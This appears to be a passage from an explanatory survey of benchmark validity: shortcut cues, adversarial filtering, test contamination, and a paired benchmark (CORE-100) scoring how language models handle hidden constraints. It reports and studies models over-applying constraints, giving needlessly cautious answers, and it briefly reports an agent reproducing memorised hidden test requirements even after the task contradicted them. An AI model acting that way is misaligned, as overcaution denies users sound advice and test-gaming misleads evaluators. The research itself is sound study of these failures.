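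In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason given is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant, or missing premise, is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the same reason support the opposite claim. The task is easier than an implicit question in one respect, because the test-taker doesn't have to think of the missing premise. But choosing the right one still seems to require some knowledge of search engines and monopolies.

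Paid workers first wrote the wrong warrant, a premise that led from the reason to the opposite claim. They then changed it as little as possible to make it support the original claim. This produced 1,970 items, including 1,210 for training and 444 for testing. In a survey, 173 people answered ten questions each and averaged 79.8%, while those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. The researchers' best model scored 56.0%.

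In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. They trained it 20 times from different random starting points, and the best run scored 77.0%, less than three points below the human average. Niven and Kao describe that average as the score of untrained people, but it covers all 173 participants, including the trained ones. BERT's median score was 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn the task at all.

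Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the knowledge to do this well, so they looked for cues in the warrants. In 64% of the items, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Workers wrote the correct warrant second, and adding "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence, which may explain the pattern.

This cue is too weak to explain BERT's score by itself. Someone who picked the warrant containing "not" and guessed on the other items would score about 57% (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). On the test items, where the cue was less reliable, the same method would score less than 52%. BERT must have combined "not" with other patterns. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in phrases such as "will not".

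To measure how well a model could do by relying on such patterns, the researchers trained BERT on incomplete items. They also tested it on a mirrored version of the dataset, explained below. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| What BERT saw | Median, original test | Best run, original test | Best run, mirrored test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, claim and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 | 53.3 |
| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 | 50.2 |
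| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 | 50.2 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 | 51.8 |

Nobody could solve the warrants-only version by reasoning, because neither warrant is correct without an argument. BERT still scored 71.2% on it in its best run. Niven and Kao explain the six-point gap between this and BERT's best score on the full task by adding the four points it gained from seeing the reason to the two it gained from seeing the claim. That sum is weak evidence because it compares only the best runs, on a test so small that sampling error alone is about two points either way. The median run did worse with the extra text than without it.

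The mirrored test is much more convincing. For every item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the opposite claim, which makes the other warrant correct, so each warrant is right once and wrong once. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. A model that gets 71% of the original items right by looking only at the warrants will get 29% of the copies right, for an average of 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50.4% on the mirrored test.

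Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This fairly describes the models they trained, but those models learned from data in which the cues helped predict the right answer. The result therefore doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better data. BERT scored above chance after training on mirrored items, though Niven and Kao attribute this to patterns linking the claims to the warrants.

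They also noticed that BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler models did, because it had learned when to ignore the word. More capable models can exploit subtler patterns in the wording, so their higher scores may still come from those patterns rather than from reasoning.

### StrategyQA's precautions

Geva and colleagues took several steps to keep such patterns out of StrategyQA. They gave writers only a single term to work from, and they balanced the answers by choosing the required "yes" or "no" at random while favouring whichever had been rarer so far. A model therefore gains little by always giving the same answer.

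Balancing the answers doesn't remove cues in the wording. In the argument task, the correct warrants were equally likely to come first or second, but BERT could still identify many of them from their words. Geva and colleagues therefore also had 23 people write the training questions and six other people write the test questions. A model can't do better on the test by learning one training writer's habits, but it could still benefit from habits that most writers share, such as making impossible situations sound silly.

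As a final precaution, the researchers rejected questions that models could already answer. They tested every new question on five fixed models and on three others that they retrained after every thousand questions, using those collected so far. They rejected a question if at least four of the five fixed models or all three of the retrained ones answered it correctly. The fixed models were meant to catch questions that were too easy, and the retrained ones to catch patterns that writers repeated.

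Some sound questions would fail these checks by luck. If the five fixed models flipped coins independently, at least four would be right with probability

(5 + 1)/32 = 18.75%,

since there are five ways for exactly four to be right and one way for all five. Three independent coin-flippers would all be right 1/8 of the time, or 12.5%. If all eight flipped independently, at least one of the rules would reject 29% of questions.

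Geva and colleagues rejected 3,305 questions, or 54% of those submitted, but this rate doesn't show how many of the rejected questions were easy or contained a cue. Independent models would have rejected far fewer questions by luck, but these eight weren't independent. All were versions of RoBERTa, and the three retrained models started as copies of three of the fixed ones. If all eight had always agreed, they would have rejected half of the questions even if they were purely guessing.

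The filter also lets weak cues through. Suppose a phrase lets each of the three retrained models answer correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right on 0.7³, or 34%, of the questions containing that phrase, and the filter will leave the other 66% in the dataset.

The RoBERTa model trained on StrategyQA, but not on other question sets first, provides better evidence that the precautions worked. It did no better on the test questions than always saying "no". If the wording had contained strong cues, a model trained on more than 2,000 of these questions should have picked up some of them. However, the filter had used RoBERTa models to remove the easy questions, so it was most likely to remove the cues that RoBERTa could detect, and a larger model might find others.

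### Testing with part of the input

BERT trained on the warrants alone is a *partial-input baseline*, a model that receives only part of what a task should require. If such a model does well, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method suits tasks in which the answer depends on combining several pieces of text. BERT's score, for example, could not reflect an understanding of the arguments, because the model received only the warrants. The method is less useful for StrategyQA, where the question is the whole input and a model may remember the necessary facts, so RoBERTa's score from the question alone could reflect knowledge.

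Katz and colleagues applied the method to implicit questions. In one condition, they replaced each question with a list of its main concepts, such as "Alfa Romeo" and "Starbucks", and asked GPT-3 which properties to look up. The table shows the share of the human-written relations that GPT-3 covered.

| Source of the questions | Concepts only | Full question |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.32 | 0.53 |
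| CREAK | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

On StrategyQA and CREAK, GPT-3 reached about 60% of its full coverage without seeing the question. It evidently used the rest of the question when available, but a high coverage score doesn't mean it worked out every relation from what the question asked.

Not all of the concepts-only score comes from shortcuts, though. A person who saw only the words "Aristotle" and "laptop" would probably think of comparing dates too, and noticing that the two belong to different eras is much of what the original question requires. The concepts-only condition was also easier in one way, because people had already picked out the relevant concepts, which GPT-3 had to identify itself when given the full question.

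A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline fails on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together revealed the answer. For example, A in the first sentence and B in the second meant "implies", while A and F meant "contradicts". Neither code word is informative alone, so a model that sees only one sentence has to guess, but a model that sees both can get every item right without understanding either sentence.

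The original SNLI data has a milder version of this problem. A BERT model scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with only the second, although guessing would give about 33%. With the second sentence and the last noun of the first, it scored 74.6%. In one example, adding the word "camera" to "The young boy is crying" led the model to the correct answer, "contradicts", because children near cameras are often smiling in the training data. A test that removed the whole first sentence would have missed this pattern.

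A model may not use a shortcut even when one exists. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took items that a partial-input baseline had answered correctly and edited the part withheld from the baseline so that the right answer changed. Models trained on complete items had learned to use that part, even when the rest strongly suggested a different answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

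A partial-input baseline is therefore best for showing that a shortcut is available. To find out whether a model uses the shortcut, researchers have to change the rest of the input and see whether the answer changes, as Niven and Kao did by reversing the claims. Li and colleagues' paired scoring applies the same idea to hidden constraints.

### Questions selected because a model failed them

StrategyQA's filter removed easy questions but made the low scores harder to interpret. It kept questions that RoBERTa models tended to get wrong, and Geva and colleagues then reported that RoBERTa models did badly on them. Critics of this kind of selection, called adversarial filtering, object that it produces questions that are hard for one model but not necessarily hard in general.

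The effect appears even when models guess at random, with each model always repeating its own answer to a given question. Three such models would each be right half the time. Removing the questions that all three got right removes an eighth of the set, and each model's score on the rest falls from 4/8 to 3/7, or 43%, which is below chance even though the remaining questions are no harder.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection with 18 models and four datasets. They used each model in turn to filter the test questions. To do this, they used simple classifiers to predict the answers from the model's internal representation of each question, then removed the questions whose answers were easiest to predict. They scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

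The results partly support the objection. Models dropped several places in the ranking when they took a test they had filtered themselves, except for the weakest models, which had little room to fall. The ranking of the other models also depended on which model had done the filtering. In ANLI, a separate dataset for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model, RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds written to fool it.

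On the two datasets with individual human ratings, people also agreed less about the questions that remained after filtering with stronger models. Some of these questions may be hard, while others may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer.

But Phang and colleagues also found that filtering made the tests harder for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one of the original datasets, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filtering, when guessing would give about 33%. With scores so close to chance, we should expect the models' ranking to change somewhat. Phang and colleagues accept adversarial filtering as a way to build harder tests, but recommend trying a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to judge how hard the questions are.

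By that standard, StrategyQA holds up fairly well. GPT-3 and PaLM, which weren't used in the filtering, are far larger than RoBERTa, yet they scored only two to five points higher when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because RoBERTa was trained on StrategyQA while the others were given only a few examples. Still, it suggests that most of the difficulty wasn't specific to RoBERTa. The experts also agreed with 94% of the official answers, which limits how many of the questions can be faulty.

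Filtering can also be too lenient, because it guards only against the models used to do it. SWAG, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, used wrong answers chosen to fool a group of simpler models. Feng and colleagues note that BERT then solved it easily. A test filtered in 2021 may likewise still contain patterns that a model from 2026 can find.

### Training on the published questions

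All these precautions work only if the model hasn't seen the question before. A model that has memorised the answers doesn't need cues in the wording, so balancing the answers or using separate writers won't stop it from being right ten times out of ten. Its written reasoning might not reveal the memorisation either, because a StrategyQA record like the one for the Black Sea question includes the relevant facts and the decomposition as well as the answer.

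Memorised answers probably had little effect on the early results. Katz and colleagues believed that their version of GPT-3 had not been trained on any of the datasets they used, and RoBERTa dates from before StrategyQA. The risk is greater for recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used 20 benchmarks to test four public models that had not yet gone through the later stages of training. When given a few test items, some of the models wrote out other items from the same benchmark, with their options and answers.

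*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how much a model's accuracy rises when it has seen the facts needed to answer the questions during training. Singh created new programming tasks with four options each. The right option depended on an arbitrary fact that the task left out, so reasoning couldn't reveal it. Singh trained two versions of each model, showing each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their answers on the same tasks. Models that hadn't seen the facts were right about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Seeing the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task.

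Rewording the tasks barely reduced the benefit, which was still 3.2 to 10.3 points. It was 2.8 to 5.6 points even after Singh changed the structure of the data or the programming interface while keeping the logic the same. Paraphrasing a published question is therefore not enough to make it safe. The exact figures don't carry over to StrategyQA because they depend on how thoroughly a model learns the answers, and Singh repeated each training record 32 times.

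Other experiments have found larger gains. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six benchmarks to a model's training data. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for one trained on a similar amount of clean data. But a third model scored 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples, so a high score doesn't prove that a model has seen the test.

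In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), models did better on a mathematics test the more copies of it were in their training data, with a sharp improvement at around 100 copies. The viral car-wash question has probably been copied far more often than a typical StrategyQA question, so it is at much greater risk of being answered from memory.

Removing exact copies of test questions from training data doesn't solve the problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for test questions that appeared in different words in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Such duplicates were widespread, although Olmo's developers had worked hard to filter them out. In controlled experiments, training on duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories, by up to 22 points, but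 did not change scores on a similar benchmark used for comparison.

Training on published questions can therefore undo StrategyQA's precautions. It is hard to say how far this has happened with any particular model, because most companies don't publish their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong. This gives a conservative estimate, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them. The method also misses questions that a model has memorized but never writes out.

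A more direct check is to change a question so that its answer changes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a programming agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements it had not been given. It kept following them after researchers changed the task to contradict them. A model that had memorised "no" for the Black Sea question might similarly keep answering "no" if the question asked about a lake 20 metres deep.

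## Whether the answer changes when the hidden constraint is removed

An edit that changes the correct answer can also reveal a fixed preference for driving. Suppose the errand is to buy a gift card from the car wash, so the user no longer needs to bring the car. A model that recommended driving because the car had to be washed should now recommend walking, while one that always recommends driving will give the same answer as before.

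Li and colleagues make this argument in the revised version of *The Model Says Walk*, and conclude that a test needs each scenario both with and without the hidden constraint. Tests often include only one of the two. For example, SaliTrap, from Wu and colleagues, has no sensible requests that a model could reject by mistake, so a model that treats every request as a trap is not penalized.

### Scoring the two versions together

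A model can make two kinds of mistake about a hidden constraint. *Missing a constraint* means following the cue even though the constraint applies, such as recommending walking to have the car washed. *Over-applying a constraint* means answering as if it applied when it doesn't, such as recommending driving 50 metres for a gift card.

Let *p*ₐ be the probability that a model chooses the constraint-respecting action in the Active version of a scenario, and *p*ᵣ the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version. The missing rate is then 1 − *p*ₐ, and the over-applying rate is *p*ᵣ. Li and colleagues define *selectivity* as the difference between the two probabilities:

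*S* = *p*ₐ − *p*ᵣ.

A model that answers "drive" whenever the errand requires the car, and only then, has a selectivity of 1. If the edit doesn't change a model's answers, *p*ₐ equals *p*ᵣ and selectivity is 0. Random guessing, a fixed preference for either action, and repeating "drive" from memory because the car-wash question went viral all score 0.

Balanced accuracy, *B*, is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions. Since the model is right with probability *p*ₐ on the first and 1 − *p*ᵣ on the second,

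*B* = (*p*ₐ + 1 − *p*ᵣ)/2 = (1 + *S*)/2.

Ordinary accuracy, the score on Active versions alone, is just *p*ₐ. Subtracting one from the other gives

*p*ₐ − *B* = (*p*ₐ + *p*ᵣ − 1)/2 = (*p*ᵣ − (1 − *p*ₐ))/2.

Ordinary accuracy therefore exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between the over-applying rate and the missing rate. It overstates the performance of a model that leans towards caution and understates that of one that leans towards the cue. Similarly, a medical test that always comes back positive would look accurate if doctors used it only on sick people.

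If a model always picks the cautious action, both probabilities are 1. Its ordinary accuracy is therefore 100%, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a milder case. On CORE-100, it chose the constraint-respecting action every time in the Active versions and 18% of the time in the Removed ones, for a selectivity of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. All its mistakes were in the Removed versions, so a test with only Active versions would have missed them.

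GPT-5.4 missed the constraint 8.4% of the time when it was present and applied it 30.6% of the time when it had been removed. This gives a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of 80.5%. Its ordinary accuracy of 91.6% is about 11 points too high because it doesn't count the second kind of mistake. GPT-5.4 trails Claude Opus 4.6 by 8 points on ordinary accuracy and by 21 on selectivity.

### Contrast sets

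*Contrast sets* are a forerunner of the paired design. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that dataset creators edit some of their test items slightly so that the correct answer changes. The edited item keeps most of the original wording, so a model that has learned to rely on cues in that wording will tend to repeat its old answer.

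One of the datasets asks whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. The argument that school uniforms emphasise economic divisions opposes the claim that pupils should wear uniforms. If the claim is changed to say that schools should ban uniforms, the same argument supports it. Most such edits took researchers between one and three minutes, so one person could produce 1,000 in about a week.

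Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets, which are edited versions of test items, for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. All ten models did worse on the edited items, by 5 to 26 points. The largest drop, from 79.9 to 54.2, was on a reading test that requires arithmetic. The edited items could have been harder, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, each answering only items someone else had written. Their scores fell by less than 7 points on all four datasets and by about 1 point or less on two. Greater difficulty may therefore explain a little of the models' decline, but probably not most of it.

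Their main measure, *contrast consistency*, is the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited item right. Selectivity is closely related. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, it can do one of four things with a pair: switch correctly, switch the wrong way round, respect the constraint both times, or follow the cue both times. A correct switch adds 1 to the difference between *p*ₐ and *p*ᵣ, a reversed switch subtracts 1, and the other two add nothing. Selectivity is therefore the share of correct switches minus the share of reversed ones, and it equals contrast consistency when there are no reversals.

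### How Li and colleagues built CORE-100

CORE-100 has 100 everyday scenarios, each in four versions. In one scenario, the Active version involves a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the Removed version changes "couch" to "lamp". The other two versions test hints by adding a clause to the Active version. One clause states the constraint, and the other is similar in length and structure but doesn't state it.

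The Active and Removed versions could differ in only one relevant fact. The user's goal, the two possible actions and the format had to stay the same. The texts could differ in length by at most two words, and their character similarity had to be at least 0.80, where 1 means identical.

Li and colleagues' broader benchmark, HOB, also has versions without the constraint, but they are much looser rewrites. In its car-wash scenario, the user wants to wash the car before a road trip tomorrow. In the rewrite, the user is picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. The road trip has gone, a friend has appeared, and the user no longer mentions owning a car. If a model changes its answer, any of these differences could be the reason. Li and colleagues ran the same checks on 100 pairs from each benchmark:

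| | CORE-100 | HOB |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in length | 0.25 words | 10.2 words |
| Average character similarity | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Average edits, in words or word pieces | 2.8 | 17.8 |
| Pairs that meet both the length and similarity standards | 100 | 4 |

The raters' preferred action had to reverse between the Active and Removed versions. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario within a round, so raters couldn't compare them and guess the purpose of the edit. Two auditors then compared each pair, and both had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

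The action that respects the constraint was listed first in 43 scenarios and second in 57. A model that always picked the first option would choose that action 43% of the time in both versions, so its selectivity would be 0.

The researchers froze their rules and analysis code on 10 July 2026, before testing the models. They logged five later amendments, including the lower threshold for naturalness, which they say they based on the ratings alone. Seventeen of the scenarios came from an earlier pilot, which could have biased them towards the hypothesis. But without those scenarios, ordinary accuracy was still 4 to 11 points too high for every model.

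Claude drafted and repaired the texts, but the official answers and the choice of scenarios were based only on human ratings and audits. A study of grammar tests, *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026), suggests that this was wise. In the study, language models checked pairs of sentences, one supposed to be acceptable and the other not. Some pairs had the support of most human judges but failed the main model's check, and the ten smaller models under test scored 18.9 points lower on those pairs than on the ones that passed. Dropping every pair that failed the check raised their scores by 5.6 points more than dropping pairs at random. If models had approved the scenarios in CORE-100, they might also have rejected sound ones that models get wrong.

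Human ratings can't correct for scenarios that Claude never thought of, however. A model is unlikely to write a question around a constraint it would overlook, so the drafts may favour constraints that models, and Claude in particular, notice easily. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on the Active versions is consistent with this bias. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, below four models from other companies, which suggests that any advantage for Claude models is small.

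### Results for ten models

In July 2026, Li and colleagues ran every version seven times on each of ten models, which had to choose between the two actions. The table shows the results as percentages, ordered by balanced accuracy.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Over-applying | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 87.6 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 92.2 |
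| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 81.6 | 90.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 19.2 | 79.5 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 22.6 | 71.4 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 24.9 | 65.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 23.7 | 63.7 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 61.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 70.5 |
| *Human raters* | 96.5 | 9.8 | 86.7 | 93.4 |

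All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so their ordinary accuracy was too high. The excess ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek R1 to 11 points for GPT-5.4.

Because the excess varies, the ranking changes too. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first to fourth, DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth, behind two open-weight models. Some of these moves depend on very few scenarios. Going by each model's most common answer, Claude Opus 4.6 over-applied the constraint in 19 scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 12, and neither missed any. First and fourth place are therefore seven scenarios apart. A new set of scenarios could easily change the order of the top few models, though Llama 4 Scout's last place is much more secure.

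The models over-applied constraints at rates from 12% to 39%, all above the raters' 10%. But the raters' figure is biased downward, because their own ratings decided which scenarios were kept and they could answer "depends". The same people also rated all three batches, and the later batches included revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already rated. They over-applied constraints in 14% of ratings in the first batch but only 3% and 7% in the next two. The two DeepSeek models may therefore be no worse than a new group of people would be. GPT-5.4's 31% and Llama 4 Scout's 39% are much harder to explain this way.

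Li and colleagues also counted how each model's most common answer changed from one version to the other. With ten models and 100 scenarios, there are 1,000 pairs of answers:

| Active version | Removed version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Respects the constraint | Follows the cue | 720 |
| Respects the constraint | Respects the constraint | 216 |
| Follows the cue | Follows the cue | 62 |
| Follows the cue | Respects the constraint | 1 |
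| No stable answer | | 1 |

The models over-applied the constraint about three and a half times as often as they missed it. But they switched correctly in 720 pairs and the wrong way in only one, whereas random switching would have produced similar numbers of each. The edit clearly moved their answers in the right direction, so the suspicion that a right answer reflects only a fixed preference holds for roughly a fifth of the pairs.

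The mistake a model makes more often seems to depend on the test. On HOB, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate when the constraint was absent (87%) than when it applied (71%), but on CORE-100 it was less accurate when the constraint was absent. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* used CORE100, an earlier set of 100 scenarios taken from HOB that is different from CORE-100, and had a language model grade the answers. It classed GPT-5.4 as balanced, with accuracy only 3 points lower on the Removed versions. On CORE-100, the difference was 22 points.

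The general tendency is more consistent. On HOB, ten of the 14 models did clearly worse without the constraint, two did about equally well, and only the two GPT-OSS models did better. However, HOB also used a model to grade answers, and people agreed with its grades least often when the constraint was absent. CORE-100 avoids this problem because a simple program can check which of two options a model chose.

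### Constraints that models still miss

Over-applying was about equally common for every kind of constraint, averaging 19% to 28%. Missing was concentrated in the presence scenarios, where *p*ₐ averaged 0.73, compared with 0.92 to almost 1.00 for the other kinds. Selectivity was 0.54 for presence and 0.72 to 0.78 for the other kinds. There are only 16 presence scenarios, but the difference in *p*ₐ (95% confidence interval 17 to 33 points) is too large to be explained by which scenarios the researchers happened to include.

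The average model did worse than usual on the Active presence scenarios and about as well as usual on the Removed ones. A model that had learned to be cautious about everything would do well on the first and badly on the second, so models haven't simply replaced one mistake with overcaution.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected action in every Active presence scenario, but the Removed versions show that at least one of them did not simply favour that action and changed its answer in some pairs. If both had chosen it in every Removed presence version too, those two models alone would have brought the ten-model average for over-applying presence constraints to 20%, but the average was 18.8%. Both probably changed their answers in most pairs, since Claude Opus 4.6 over-applied a constraint in only 19 scenarios of any kind, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 17.

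### The same tendency in riddles

Models also treat plain questions as trick questions. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) edited the trick out of 30 well-known riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

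Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones. The 100 people tested, who each answered six items, scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the edited ones. In 91% of the models' errors on the edited riddles, the model gave an inventive reading where a literal one was enough.

The people were asked the same question as the models and mostly gave the literal answer, even though asking how the cowboy's stay is possible might reasonably lead a listener to look for a trick. The models answered without extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, adapted to most of the edited riddles, so the weakness isn't universal.

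Memorization explains part of the result. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each riddle, some could continue up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. This explanation fits CORE-100 less well, because most of its Active versions are not famous questions. Models may be looking for a catch where there is none, a habit they could have learned from riddles and viral tests, but nobody has tested this directly.

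An earlier study, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), supports the same conclusion. It paired 97 well-known logic puzzles with versions whose answers were meant to be obvious, and all the models it tested did much better on the originals.

### What selectivity leaves out

Balanced accuracy treats the two mistakes as equally bad, but a user might not. Someone who walks to collect a couch has wasted the trip, while someone who drives to collect a lamp has lost very little. Suppose missing a constraint is nine times as bad as over-applying it, and the constraint applies with probability *q*. The cautious action is then better when 9*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 10%, so a good adviser who was unsure would over-apply constraints fairly often. This is a reasonable defence of caution in unclear cases, but not when the item is clearly easy to carry, like an ordinary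 lamp. The model with the highest selectivity therefore won't necessarily give the most useful advice.

A selectivity of 0 doesn't prove that a model ignored the constraint, either. In the distance experiment on open-weight models, changing a 10-metre errand from coffee to a car wash moved Qwen3-4B's score from +26.7 to +12.8. The shift was large, but both scores overwhelmingly favour walking, so selectivity would be about 0. GPT-OSS-120B's score moved only from +0.9 to −2.1, but this raised its probability of answering "drive" from 29% to 89%, for a selectivity of 0.60. Selectivity measures whether the constraint changes the answer, which depends partly on how strongly the model favoured one action to begin with.

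High selectivity is also hard to interpret, because a model could pass the couch-and-lamp pair by associating couches with vans and lamps with walking, without considering what a person can carry. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that failing a contrast set shows that a model lacks the intended ability, but passing one can't confirm that the model has it, because there are always further edits that nobody has tried. For example, the question could specify a couch for a doll's house, which a person can easily carry.

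Forced choice may also make the models look better than they would in conversation. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first on CORE-100 but avoided the trap in only 14.4% of SaliTrap's requests, where it had to write a free answer and object without being prompted. In another 33.2%, it recognised the problem but went along anyway. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap is due to the format, but choosing the sensible option from a pair is evidently easier than volunteering that a user's plan won't work.

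CORE-100 is also entirely in English. Its official answers reflect the raters' everyday preferences, and no experts reviewed the scenarios that involve medicine or law. The scores are for the versions of the ten models available in July 2026, run with each provider's default reasoning settings.

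## Whether hints, prompts or longer thinking repair the failure

If a model that recommends walking to the car wash knows that the car must be there but fails to use that fact, then reminding it, asking it to list what the errand requires, or letting it think for longer should each correct the answer. If the model can't work out the missing step, it needs to be told the step, and general advice to think harder won't help much.

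A reminder can also do harm. If it only makes a model answer "drive" more often, regardless of the errand, accuracy on Active versions rises but selectivity does not. Selectivity is therefore the better measure of whether a reminder repairs the failure.

### Stating the constraint

Li and colleagues tested this with the two clauses they had written for CORE-100. One states the constraint without recommending an action, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. The other is irrelevant. If any extra text made models more careful, both clauses would improve accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

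| Model | Active version | With irrelevant clause | With constraint stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 80.6 | 96.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 86.0 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 87.9 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
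| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |

The irrelevant clause made almost no difference. Models scored up to 16 points higher when the constraint was stated than when the irrelevant clause was added, and those that had missed the most constraints improved the most. With the constraint stated, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B each made over 80% fewer errors than on the plain Active versions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rate fell only from 6% to 5%.

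Most of these models can evidently apply the constraint once they have it, so applying it is not their main difficulty. But the result doesn't show that they already had it without the clause. The clause would help a model that never recalled the couch's weight just as much as one that recalled it but didn't use it, and it would also help a model that had assumed some unusual situation.

Li and colleagues added the clauses only to Active versions. Telling a model that the lamp is light might stop it from over-applying the constraint, which is the more common mistake on CORE-100, but this experiment doesn't test that.

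An earlier version of *The Model Says Walk* reported that a subtle hint, such as emphasising "my car", raised accuracy on HOB by 15 points, from 59% to 75%. This probably overstates the benefit, because 59% is about what you get by combining the 69% score on basic scenarios with the 51% score on rewrites that remove the constraint. Compared with the basic scenarios alone, the gain is about five points.

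### Errors when the prompt contains the constraint

Models sometimes fail even when the prompt seems to contain the deciding condition. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 500 everyday questions with two options each. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2%, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning chat model 36.4%. The researchers describe the constraints as stated in the prompt, yet three of the four models had error rates well above the 0% to 5% that models had on CORE-100 when the constraint was stated.

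The likely reason is that a "stated" constraint here is closer to a hidden constraint with a strong hint. Hu and colleagues discarded questions whose constraint was "too explicit". One of the remaining questions asks whether to bring a compact tractor to a ramp, where a mechanic is waiting to watch its drive belt under load. The prompt describes the mechanic's task, but the reader still has to infer that the tractor must be there.

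Other questions do state the requirement. In one, the payroll department scans receipts, while a toll agency needs the original for a refund. The official answer is to give payroll a copy, although payroll could scan the original and return it. GPT wrote the scenarios, Claude proofread them, and the researchers removed weak ones, but the questions didn't get independent human ratings like those for CORE-100. Still, Gemini matched 96.4% of the official answers, so disputable questions probably don't explain most of the other models' errors.

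The errors resemble those on CORE-100's presence questions. Of the questions in which equipment had to be connected or running for a test, 59% were failed by at least one of the four models. The same was true of 56% of the questions in which someone had to read a number off the item itself, and 12% of those about attached labels. Hu and colleagues caution that they didn't design these categories for comparison.

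They explain such errors as a competition between patterns learned in training. Suppose the model weighs a tempting pattern *s* against a correct pattern *c*. Each starts with a weight π that reflects how common it was in training, and the prompt can multiply or divide either weight by at most *B*. Then

weight(*s*) / weight(*c*) ≥ (1/*B*²) × π(*s*)/π(*c*).

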